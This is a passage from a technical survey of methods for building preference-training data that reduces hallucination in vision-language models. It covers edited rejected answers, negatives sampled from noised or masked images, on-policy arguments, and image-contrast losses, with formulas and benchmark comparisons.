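Changing a few words in place leaves the rest of the sentence alone, but this isn't always possible. In 2023, Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed errors instead of adding them for HA-DPO, the method in their paper *Beyond Hallucinations*. They had GPT-4 correct the hallucinations in descriptions written by a vision-language model, then used the corrected version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. But GPT-4 doesn't write like the smaller model, so training on these pairs could have simply taught the smaller model to imitate GPT-4's phrasing. To prevent this, they had GPT-4 rewrite both responses in the same style.

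Rewriting both responses can add or lose details in each, and it means the rejected response is no longer exactly what the model wrote. The two texts may also stop matching phrase by phrase. Sarkar and colleagues show an HA-DPO pair in which the changes run through the whole description, next to one of their own that replaces individual words and phrases.

VaPR also rewrites both responses when the answer is a bare "Yes" or "No". GPT-4o expands the reference into a sentence and writes the opposite sentence as the rejected response. The two can still differ in wording unrelated to the error. In one pair, the chosen response is "No, there are no people shown in the picture" and the rejected one is "Yes, there are people visible in the image", which also replaces "shown" with "visible" and "picture" with "image". If GPT-4o made such substitutions consistently on one side, they would become a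 surface cue for which response was rejected.

### Training only on the changed phrases

If an editor has changed one word, it seems wasteful to train on the whole sentence. With DPO, the unchanged words after an edit still contribute small differences that have nothing to do with the error. HALVA removes these by comparing only the phrases that the editor replaced. For $N$ replaced phrases, with $P(c_i)$ the probability that the model assigns to the correct phrase and $P(h_i)$ the probability of the false one, the loss is

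$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)} .$$

The model computes each phrase's probability given the image, the instruction and the preceding text in the response that contains the phrase. In the planes example, suppose the model gives "four" a probability of 0.3 and "six" a probability of 0.1 after "There are". The loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If the probabilities were swapped, the loss would be −log 0.25, or about 1.39.

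HALVA's loss uses the model's actual probabilities, so phrases that the model gets wrong count for more from the first step of training. With DPO, every pair starts with the same loss, whether or not the model already prefers the correct answer.

Without a reference model in this part of the loss, nothing stops the model from drifting. Sarkar and colleagues add a second term that penalises changes in the model's token probabilities on ordinary instruction data. When they made this term very weak, the model sometimes fell into loops. When asked for a one-sentence caption of a painting, it kept repeating phrases about white houses and pink houses.

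On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HALVA reduced the response-level CHAIR score from 50.0 to 41.4. HA-DPO reduced it further, to 38.2, but its model mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's images than before training (49.8%, down from 51.0%), while HALVA's mentioned more (53.0%). On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, HALVA reduced the CHAIR score much less, from 47.2 to 45.4.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a model with HA-DPO's method on HALVA's pairs, to separate the effect of the edited pairs from that of the loss. The table compares the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MME-Hall consists of questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, and has a maximum score of 800.

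| Training method | Pairs | Object-level CHAIR (lower is better) | AMBER F1 | MME-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.4 | 74.7 | 648.3 |
| HA-DPO | HA-DPO | 11.0 | 78.1 | 618.3 |
| HA-DPO | HALVA | 14.6 | 77.7 | 631.7 |
| HALVA | HALVA | 11.7 | 83.4 | 665.0 |

Training with HA-DPO's method on HALVA's edited pairs barely reduced hallucination in descriptions, while training on HA-DPO's own pairs reduced it considerably. One likely reason is that HA-DPO's rejected descriptions contain real mistakes by a vision-language model, whereas a language model made up the errors in HALVA's. HALVA's detailed descriptions also average 11 replaced phrases in 71 words, so the rejected version has errors almost everywhere. Unlike a phrase-level loss, a loss over the whole response can't separate the replacements the model was likely to get wrong from the rest.

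Edited responses can still be useful with ordinary DPO. VaPR used it with lighter edits and improved LLaVA-1.5 on most of its benchmarks. But the same pairs can help a lot or very little depending on the loss, so results for one combination of pairs and loss don't carry over to another.

### Two controls on VaPR

Wadhawan and colleagues tested whether VaPR's improvement could have come from its chosen answers alone, since they had selected and balanced these carefully and a model might benefit from seeing them again. They gave the same models ordinary supervised fine-tuning on VaPR, and all six got worse on all ten benchmarks. The average score of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell only from 43.8 to 42.7, but that of Qwen2.5VL-7B, a much stronger model, fell from 67.3 to 59.0.

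Selection therefore can't explain the improvement. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to a small dataset. The origin of the answers may also matter, since LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on the mixture they come from and so had little to gain from them. Imitating these older and often short answers may have made the Qwen models worse.

The control doesn't isolate what the editing contributes, because DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. It adds the rejected responses, and it measures every change against the reference model. A comparison that kept DPO and the chosen answers but replaced the careful edits with careless ones would show this more directly.

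The other control replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open language model, using the same prompts. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the resulting models achieved 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's edits. This is encouraging for anyone who can't send data to a commercial service, but the percentage is easy to misread. It is a share of the total score, and the models already had most of that score before preference training. The averages over the ten benchmarks are more informative:

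| Model | Before training | Qwen3-32B's edits | GPT-4o's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2VL-2B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 61.4 | 61.3 | 61.5 |

Qwen3's edits gave about 70% of the improvement that GPT-4o's edits gave for LLaVA, and about 84% for Qwen2VL-2B. Qwen2.5VL-3B hardly changed with either editor, and by the 99% measure it would have passed with no training.

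The two datasets also differed in size, with 8,000 pairs from Qwen3 and 10,000 from GPT-4o. Wadhawan and colleagues left out captions and general reasoning because Qwen3 often failed to change words that depended on each other. When it turned a bathroom into a kitchen, for example, it kept the large bathtub, while GPT-4o changed the bathtub to an oven. A kitchen with a bathtub seems wrong from the text alone, so such pairs would teach a model to notice odd combinations of words. The result therefore supports using open editors for short answers about colours, counts and positions, but it doesn't show whether they work for long descriptions.

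### Whether models learn to recognise the editing

Large developers have disagreed about whether inserted errors belong in preference data. Meta used them for the vision version of Llama 3. According to its 2024 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had a text-only language model introduce subtle errors into answers from the supervised fine-tuning data, then used the edited answers as the rejected responses. Meta combined these pairs with human comparisons, so readers can't tell from Llama 3's scores how much the edits contributed.

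ByteDance avoided the technique for Seed1.5-VL. According to its 2025 technical report, a reward model trained on such pairs learns the pattern that distinguishes edited text from original text. It can then rank the training pairs correctly without learning to judge whether a response fits the image, and the pattern doesn't help it score ordinary, unedited responses.

VaPR's minimal edits partly address this objection. Changing "four" to "six" leaves no difference in length or sentence structure for a model to pick up. A model can still pick up on the choice of word, because the words in reference answers reflect how often things appear in real photographs, while the replacements reflect the editor's habits.

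A short calculation shows how much this could give away. Let $p(a)$ be the share of reference answers with the number $a$, and $q(b \mid a)$ the chance that the editor replaces $a$ with $b$. For a pair of responses that differ only in having $a$ or $b$, the odds that $a$ is the original are

$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b \mid a)}{p(b)\,q(a \mid b)} .$$

Suppose that 8% of the reference answers say "four" and 2% say "six", and that the editor is as likely to change a "four" to "six" as a "six" to "four". In the resulting pairs, "four" is the correct answer four times as often as "six", so a model that always preferred "four" would be right on 80% of them without using the images.

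VaPR's printed examples suggest this is a real possibility. Eight of them swap one number for another, and in seven the new number is larger. The sample is tiny and was chosen for illustration, but photographs often show small numbers of things, which leaves an editor more room to go up than down. The penalty list may make the problem worse. It stops the editor from repeating one wrong colour, but once the common colours are on the list, the editor has to use rarer ones such as turquoise and teal. A model could then learn that unusual colours are usually wrong.

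By the same formula, a developer can make the odds even by making edits from $a$ to $b$ as common as edits from $b$ to $a$. VaPR's equal sampling of "yes" and "no" already achieves this for yes-or-no answers. For counts, a developer could match each pair that changes "four" to "six" with a pair from another photograph that changes "six" to "four". The balance would also need to hold within each kind of question, because the question is part of the model's input, and "four" is a far more likely answer to "How many wheels does the car have?" than to a question about planes.

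ByteDance's objection concerns reward models, but DPO can have the same problem because it only trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If "six" is usually in the rejected response, training can reduce the loss by making "six" less likely for every image. The model would then undercount when a photograph shows six planes.

Some evidence suggests that VaPR's models learned more than this. Each group in NaturalBench pairs two similar images with two questions whose correct answers differ between the images. A model that favours certain words regardless of the image can't get all four answers right. After training on VaPR, LLaVA-1.5-7B got all four right in 14.5% of groups, up from 12.7%. Minimal edits can therefore teach a model something about images, but the gain is small, and the model may also have learned the editor's habits.

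## Drawing wrong answers from the model itself

An editor such as GPT-4o can write plausible mistakes that the model in training would never make. Developers can instead get wrong answers from the model in training by weakening or removing its image input. The model still answers, relying on which words usually go together in text. Developers hope these are mistakes the model also makes, though less often, when the image is clear.

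Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, give an example in which the right word is "bear". As they add noise to the image features, the probability of "bear" falls and the probabilities of "person", "man" and "woman" rise above it. They attribute this to training on far more text than image-text pairs, which leads the language model to rely on patterns learned from text when the image provides little information.

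### Noise, one token at a time

The second stage of POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, damages the image with diffusion noise. After $k$ steps of noise, the image is

$$x^{(k)} = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon , \qquad \bar\xi_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k} \xi_i ,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution. Each $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so the product shrinks with every step and the noise gains weight. If $\bar\xi_k$ is 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise.

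The model does not write a free answer to this noisy image. At each position, it receives the correct answer up to that point and predicts one token:

$$y^{n}_{i} = \arg\max_{t}\; \pi_\theta\big(t \mid x^{(k)}, q, y_{w,<i}\big),$$

where $q$ is the instruction and $y_{w,<i}$ is the correct answer before position $i$. In the knife example, the model predicts "fork" instead of "plate", and then predicts the next token as if the answer had said "plate". The rejected response therefore returns to the correct text after each error, and most of its words match the chosen response. The model produces these responses afresh during training, because its mistakes change as it learns.

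When Amirloo and colleagues tried predicting each token separately, they noticed that it can change one part of a phrase and leave the rest. If the correct phrase is "a parking meter", the noise might turn "parking" into "fire", but the model would still predict "meter" next because it sees "parking" in the correct text. The result, "a fire meter", is nonsense that the model would hardly ever write.

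Zhou and colleagues tested the noise on LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without GPT-4V's edited answers. Lower is better for the two CHAIR scores, and higher is better for the other two.

| Source of rejected responses | Response-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| Edited answers | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
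| Noisy images | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Noise alone reduced hallucination less than edits alone did. It also slightly lowered the POPE score, although Zhou and colleagues write that it helped on every benchmark. The full method trains for three epochs (passes through the data) on edits and then one more with noise, so some of its advantage over edits alone may come from the longer training.

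The same ablation also covers four general benchmarks, but its baseline scores for these are wrong. They repeat the scores that Zhou and colleagues' main comparison gives for a model trained on VLFeedback. As a result, noise alone seems to lower the score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 31.2 to 30.7, but LLaVA-1.5's correct baseline was 30.5.

Later tests were less favourable. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, ran POVID's published model on Object HalBench and found hallucinated objects in 50.7% of its responses, against 55.7% for LLaVA-1.5. On AMBER's writing task, the rates were 34.3% against 34.7%. When Amirloo and colleagues trained the stronger LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 of POVID's edited pairs, adding POVID's noise lowered seven of the eight scores they report. The large gain from noise in the original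 experiment may therefore depend on the setup.

### Masking the image and completing the sentence

Amirloo and colleagues designed Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling to avoid these problems. It stops the language model from attending to most of the vectors that the image encoder produces, without changing the pixels. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each vector and hides the vector if the number is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.99, which leaves about one vector in a hundred visible, gave the best results. Amirloo and colleagues think the threshold has to be so high because LLaVA-1.6 encodes images with a lot of redundancy.

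The method then cuts each sentence of the correct answer at a random point, and the model completes it using the masked image. Suppose the answer is "There are four planes in the sky. They are flying in formation." If the first cut comes after "There are", the model might continue with "two birds in the sky". For the second sentence, the model is given the correct first sentence, not the one about birds, and might write "They are flying over a city." Because the model always writes to the end of the sentence, the method avoids phrases like "fire meter", but the sentences may not fit together.

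Given the start of a short answer, such as "Yes, there is", the model can often finish the sentence correctly without an image. The method therefore swaps an opening "yes" or "no" half of the time.

Some completions merely rephrase the original. To catch these, a separate text model converts both responses into vectors. If their cosine similarity is above 0.97, the vision-language model generates another completion. After five attempts, it writes a whole response from the masked image without following the correct one. The filter doesn't check whether the new response is wrong, so it would pass a correct answer in very different words. It may also discard a good hard negative if two long descriptions differ only in the number of planes.

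Amirloo and colleagues compared several sources of rejected responses on LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same 5,000 prompts and chosen responses for each. The MMHal-Bench scores in the table come from a version in which the judge, GPT-4o, sees the image. LLaVA-Bench scores answers to open-ended questions, and recall is the share of known objects that a description mentions. Higher is better for every measure.

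| Source of rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| Sentence completion, noisy image | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 75.16 |
| Sentence completion, masked image | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| Masked image, new responses during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |

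Masking did better than noise on all four measures. With noisy images, the responses tended to mention the blur, which reveals little about how the model misreads a clear photograph. Masking also matched or beat GPT-4V's edits on most measures, and it doesn't need an outside editor. However, masking improved the MMHal-Bench score only when the model produced new responses during training. The model also mentioned more objects than before, which makes its descriptions more complete but gives it more chances to make mistakes.

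Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a simpler version for MMPR, a set of about 3 million preference pairs. They sample a response from an InternVL2 model and use it as the chosen response. To make the rejected response, they remove the second half of the chosen one and have the model complete the text without the image. They claim only that the rejected response will contain more errors than the chosen one, which may contain some too.

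Wang, Chen and colleagues built about 750,000 pairs this way, for questions without a clear correct answer. In their comparison on one dataset, image-free completion used 571.2 tokens per pair, while RLAIF-V, a 2024 method that splits responses into individual claims and checks each one, used 992.7.

To compare the quality of the pairs, they took RLAIF-V's prompts and chosen responses, changed only the rejected ones, and trained InternVL2-8B on each version:

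| Source of rejected responses | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4 | 40.6 |
| POVID | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| SeVa (distorted images) | 9.1 | 39.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 32.3 |
| Image-free completion | 7.6 | 31.3 |

The last two rows differ by about one response on each benchmark, so the method that takes less work did as well as claim-by-claim checking. Both did better than the methods that use distorted images. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which includes clean images and plain text but not corrupted images. They found that the models responded much worse to noisy images, which are unfamiliar inputs, than to text alone, so the resulting responses are too easy to reject.

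Rejected responses made by image-free completion tend to be shorter than the chosen ones, a weakness these scores do not measure. In MMPR, the chosen responses average 211 tokens and the rejected ones 171. The two share their first half, so almost all of the difference must come from the second, where the image-free text is nearly 40% shorter. A model could reduce its loss on many pairs by learning to write more after the midpoint. Matching the lengths of the two endings would remove this cue.

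The position of the cut also matters. If a description gives the number of planes in its first sentence, before the cut, both responses contain the correct count, and the model learns nothing about counting from the pair. Random cuts in every sentence, as in Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling, spread the errors more evenly. Wang, Chen and colleagues have the model start some responses by describing the image or giving background knowledge, so that it has more context when it completes them without the image and the quality doesn't drop too far.

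### Whole answers to distorted images

Other methods let the model write its entire response from a damaged image. BPO, by Pi and colleagues, does this by adding noise to the image encoder's output. It keeps the dataset's answers as the chosen responses and draws about 168,000 examples in nearly equal parts from ShareGPT-V's detailed captions, LLaVAR's questions about images with text, and LLaVA-Instruct. BPO also uses edited answers written by LLaVA's language model.

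*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SeVa, which uses the model's own answer to the original image as the chosen response and its answer to a distorted copy as the rejected one. The images and questions come from the parts of the LLaVA 665K mixture about text in images. SeVa doesn't use the dataset's answers, and no person or stronger model checks the model's answers, so the method can be applied to any collection of images and questions.

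SeVa's results depend on the distortion. The table below gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on MM-Vet, which GPT-4 grades, after training on pairs from different distortions.

| Distortion | MM-Vet |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.5 |
| Random flip | 33.7 |
| Random crop and resize | 33.8 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that medium distortion works best. They count weak noise as medium because a flip or a crop changes the image less. The choice of distortion hardly affects scores on the other benchmarks. On POPE, all the distortions score between 86.5 and 86.8, up from 85.9.

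The benefit from mirror images is surprising because flipping an image doesn't change which objects it shows or how many. Zhu and colleagues suggest that flipping makes text harder to read, which would matter for their questions. Training may also have helped by changing the style of the answers. They observe that SeVa's models give more detailed descriptions, which a GPT-4 grader may prefer. A gain on MM-Vet alone is therefore weak evidence that the rejected answers contained useful visual errors. On GQA, which has short answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.0 to 60.7.

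### When the rejected answer is correct

A model may answer correctly despite the distortion, and SeVa's filtering suggests how often this might happen. Zhu and colleagues started with 16,000 questions and had about 8,000 left after dropping those for which the model gave identical answers with and without the distortion.

The filter removes only pairs whose two answers match exactly. If the model answers "Canon" from the clear image and "The brand is Canon" from the noisy one, the pair stays in the data with a correct answer marked as rejected. If this happened in one tenth of the remaining pairs, 800 would train the model to prefer certain wordings without teaching it anything about the image. A pair can also be reversed, with the wrong answer marked as chosen, if the model miscounts the planes in the clear photograph and gets the number right by luck in the noisy one. Keeping a verified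 dataset answer as the chosen response prevents reversed pairs, but not pairs in which both answers are correct.

Even with the image removed completely, a model can often answer correctly from language habits. It will probably say that a banana is yellow with or without a picture, and most bananas in photographs are yellow. Image-free answers are most likely to be wrong when a scene is unusual. A developer who uses every image-free answer as a rejected response would also reject many true statements about ordinary scenes, and training could make the model less likely to state them.

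Checking answers against a reference can mark correct answers as wrong. For questions with a clear correct answer, Wang, Chen and colleagues sample several solutions using the undamaged image and reject those that do not match the reference. They leave out sets such as VQAv2, where the reference is a single word or phrase, because a correct answer would fail the match if it were a full sentence or a synonym. They warn that such false rejections can harm training. Questions with numerical or multiple-choice answers are less prone to this problem.

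The best distortion therefore also depends on the question. A slight blur may hide a street sign but leave the number of planes obvious. Amirloo and colleagues found it difficult to set one level of noise for all images, and it is difficult for different questions about one image too. A developer could increase the distortion until the answer changes, then check that the new answer is wrong.

### Whether the model has to be able to give both answers

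Drawing wrong answers from the model also helps keep the rejected response on-policy, meaning that the model itself is likely to produce it. Yang and colleagues argue that whether DPO works depends largely on whether the responses are on-policy, including the chosen one. They call a response on-policy if the reference model assigns it a probability above a small threshold.

Their argument starts from the penalty in the objective behind DPO. This penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model:

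$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0 and the trained model gives it a probability above 0, the KL divergence between them is infinite. A model that follows an objective penalizing this divergence can therefore never learn to produce that response, even if it is the chosen one in every pair.

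Actual language models give no response a probability of exactly 0, so the penalty is finite. Suppose training raises a response's probability from $10^{-20}$ to 0.1. That response then adds 0.1 × log($10^{19}$), or about 4.4, to the sum. With $\beta = 0.1$, this subtracts 0.44 from the reward, which a good enough response could outweigh. The penalty rules out a response completely only in the limit where its original probability goes to 0.

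Yang and colleagues' second argument, about the gradient, concerns such small probabilities. DPO's reward depends on how much a response's probability has risen relative to the reference model, however unlikely the response remains. Suppose that the reference model gives a chosen response a log-probability of −60 and training raises it to −20, while the rejected response's log-probability stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward margin is 4, and the sigmoid part of the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so DPO gives the pair little further weight. Yet the chosen response still has a probability of about two in a billion, so the model will almost never generate it.

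Yang and colleagues object to the edited answers in POVID and HALVA for a simpler reason. They argue that training a model to reject mistakes it does not make leaves its usual mistakes in place. They accept the chosen answers in such pairs as on-policy if the model saw them during supervised fine-tuning.

DPO can still learn something from unlikely responses because it adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, even though none of its tokens is unusual for the model. If GPT-4V changes one number in a sentence that the model wrote, only that number may be unlikely, and training can still raise its probability. The argument therefore applies best to answers whose whole style differs from the model's own. Yang and colleagues themselves use the average log-probability per token to measure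 how far a response is from what the model usually writes.

Their remedy, OPA-DPO, first makes the corrected answers more likely:

1. The model answers questions about undamaged images.
2. GPT-4V marks the hallucinations and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and the reference answers makes both more likely.
4. Preference training starts from this new model, which also becomes the reference model.

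The last step also includes image-contrast pairs and a term that keeps the chosen responses from becoming less likely. Yang and colleagues used 4,800 examples and tested LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, with and without the supervised step. The table gives the object coverage and the share of responses that contain a hallucination.

| Training | 7B hallucination (%) | 7B coverage (%) | 13B hallucination (%) | 13B coverage (%) |
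|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Supervised step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| Preference step only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Both steps | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Adding the supervised step roughly halved the hallucination rate for both models. For the smaller model, however, the two steps reduced hallucination by 11.5 and 12.1 points separately and by 23.1 points together, as one would expect if their effects simply added up. The larger model is better evidence for the theory, because its combined reduction of 19.0 points exceeds the 14.7-point sum of the separate reductions.

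Yang and colleagues also looked at 200 responses that GPT-4V had changed substantially. Preference training alone barely changed the probability of the corrected versions, while the supervised step followed by preference training raised it greatly. This fits their account of what DPO fails to learn. But the supervised step's starting learning rate was 20 times that of the preference step, so it would have changed the model more in any case. A fairer test would give both models the same amount of supervised training and vary only whether it included the corrected answers.

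Supervised training raised coverage, but preference training lowered it below its original level, with or without the supervised step. The preference-trained models leave out uncertain details, and part of the reduction in hallucination comes from including less detail.

RLAIF-V has the model answer the same question several times from the undistorted image. A checking model counts the errors, and the response with fewer errors becomes the chosen one. Both responses are on-policy because neither is corrected. In Yang and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V reduced the model's hallucination rate on AMBER to 16.2% with 16,000 pairs and kept coverage at 50.4%. OPA-DPO had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER but a higher one on MMHal-Bench, at 45% against 38%. OPA-DPO used fewer pairs, but it also benefited from the earlier method because it used RLAIF-V's chosen responses as its reference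 answers.

RLAIF-V is limited to choosing between answers the model generates. If the model wrongly outputs "six planes" every time, no pair will correct the count. Yang and colleagues think this limitation is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds of training. Correcting an answer can add a fact that the model keeps missing.

A published dataset is also on-policy only for the models that generated its responses. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, trained the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several public sets and measured response-level CHAIR on Object HalBench. The score fell from 14.1 to 11.8 with RLAIF-V's pairs, to 10.5 with POVID's and to 9.9 with BPO's. RLAIF-V had been far ahead of POVID on LLaVA-1.5, but it lost that lead on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not generated its responses.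 Developers who want on-policy data need to rerun the sampling procedure on their own model.

### Errors that are likely and depend on the image

A good rejected answer should be one the model might give, and wrong because the model ignored the image. Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that randomly distorting the image doesn't guarantee either property. Their method, MBPO, selects suitable questions and then alters each image to make the correct answer less likely.

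They select questions with a measure called image information gain. For a question $q$, an image $I$ and an answer $o$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIG}(o,q,I) = \log p_\theta(o \mid q, I) - \log p_\theta(o \mid q, I_b),$$

where $I_b$ is a completely black image of the same size. If "There are four planes" has a log-probability of −20 with the photograph and −26 with the black image, its gain is 6. An answer saying that a banana is yellow might have a gain near 0, because the model expects it anyway. MBPO uses 10,000 examples with a high gain and keeps their dataset answers as chosen. This should also reduce the number of correct answers marked as rejected, since the model is unlikely to guess these answers without the image.

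However, a high gain does not prove that an answer is true. A model that misreads the photograph could assign "six planes" a much higher probability with the picture than without it. Long answers can also have a high gain because the formula sums over tokens.

The method next makes small changes to the pixels to lower the probability of the correct answer. In each of 20 steps, it computes how every pixel affects that probability, moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers it, and keeps the total change within a limit. The model then answers the question from the altered image, and its answer becomes the rejected response. People can hardly see these changes, which hide the evidence the model needs.

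When Liu, Xiong and colleagues ask Qwen2-VL-7B about the main historical landmarks in such an image, it answers with the Colosseum and the Pantheon, famous landmarks that often come up together in text. With random noise, its answer mentions only a castle. The first answer is specific and follows the question, so it makes a better hard negative.

MBPO trains on these pairs with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares responses to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. In each pair, the chosen response gets a reward of 2 and the rejected one gets 0. MBPO also uses about 2,000 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The model writes 16 responses to each during training, and a script rewards the correct ones. The table gives response-level CHAIR on Object HalBench.

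| Training data | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| Pairs from random noise | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Pairs from targeted changes | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Questions with checked answers | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Targeted pairs and checked answers | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Targeted changes worked much better than random noise on both models, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. SeVa's results show that the strength of random noise matters, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested only one kind. The noise in their example was strong enough to make the models ignore the question, so weaker noise might have done better.

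Training on the targeted pairs lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on some benchmarks, from 3.68 to 3.56 on MMHal-Bench and from 62.2 to 61.3 on MM-Vet. Both scores rose above their starting points only when training included the questions with checked answers.

Training on those short questions alone reduced hallucination in descriptions, and by more than training on the random-noise pairs did. HALVA's training on false descriptions, by contrast, did not improve answers to yes-or-no questions. If an instruction dataset contains many questions with reliable short answers, sampling responses and checking them is a strong alternative to distorting images.

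## Changing the image while the answer stays the same

A model can learn to tell two responses apart by their wording, without using the image. To test whether this happens with real preference data, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 response-contrast pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored similarly on MMHal-Bench, so the model could get most of the measurable benefit from the text alone. MMHal-Bench is too small to detect slight differences, but it should have shown a large contribution from the images.

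A formula in *PEA-DPO* helps to explain the result. It splits the model's preference for the chosen response into a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image $m$:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)} + \big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)} .$$

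Here $q$ is the instruction and $\ell(y)$ is how much the image raises the log-probability of a response $y$. Suppose the model gives "There are four planes" a log-probability 8 higher than "There are six planes" when it has both the photograph and the question, and 7 higher when it has only the question. The image accounts for 1 of the 8. DPO rewards an increase in the total difference, whether it comes from the image or from the question alone.

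### The image-contrast loss

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds a second loss in which the response stays the same and the image changes. For the original image $m_w$, a rejected image $m_l$ and the chosen response $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

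Suppose that the reference model gives "There are four planes" a log-probability of −20 with the original photograph and −21 with a copy from which an editor has erased two planes. If training merely makes the model fonder of the word "four", both values might rise by 3. The margin is then 0 and the loss stays at 0.69. If the values instead move to −19 and −25, the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is

$$0.1 \times \big[(-19+20)-(-25+21)\big] = 0.5 ,$$

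and the loss falls to 0.47. Only a change that depends on the image can reduce it.

This loss never includes a wrong answer, so mDPO combines it with ordinary DPO on response-contrast pairs. The loss can also fall if the response becomes less likely with the rejected image but no more likely with the original. This is one reason mDPO adds a term to keep the chosen response likely.

### Crops, noise and masks

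The easiest way to make a rejected image is to damage a copy of the original. mDPO crops "0–20%" of the photograph, which could mean that it keeps at most a fifth of the photograph or that it cuts off at most a fifth. Keeping so little would usually lose some of the four planes, but cutting off so little would often leave all four in view, so the answer would still be correct.

Wang and colleagues' wording fits both readings, and later papers do not settle which is correct. *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) repeats the phrase about 0–20% cropping. *PEA-DPO* describes mDPO's rejected image as completely uninformative, which fits a small window better, and a small window also suits the purpose of the loss. Anyone who repeats the method should check the released code and report how much of the image the crop keeps.

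Other methods add noise to the image. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, which introduces SymMPO, lists MFPO, CHiP and OPA-DPO as examples. A developer can also black out the whole image or hide random blocks of it. All of these methods are easy to apply to a large dataset, but they change the image without regard to what the answer says.

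PEA-DPO's own method is meant to hide important content without using an object detector. It makes 30 copies of the image, each with a random 9% masked, and compares them with the original using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors. The copy least similar to the original becomes the rejected image. Every mask covers the same amount of the image, so a lower similarity suggests that the mask has hidden more important content.

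Trying many masks makes it likely that at least one hides the evidence for the answer. If each mask has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 30 does is $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. But the CLIP comparison uses only the original and masked images, not the question. If the question is about a small plane in the corner of a photograph that mostly shows an airport terminal, the mask that changes CLIP's similarity most may cover the terminal and leave the plane visible.

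### Removing or replacing a named object

Wu and colleagues start from the text instead. Their method, EMPO, makes a rejected image in these steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini names the objects in the instruction and the response.
2. An object detector finds them in the image.
3. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, removes 30% of them or replaces them with plausible alternatives.
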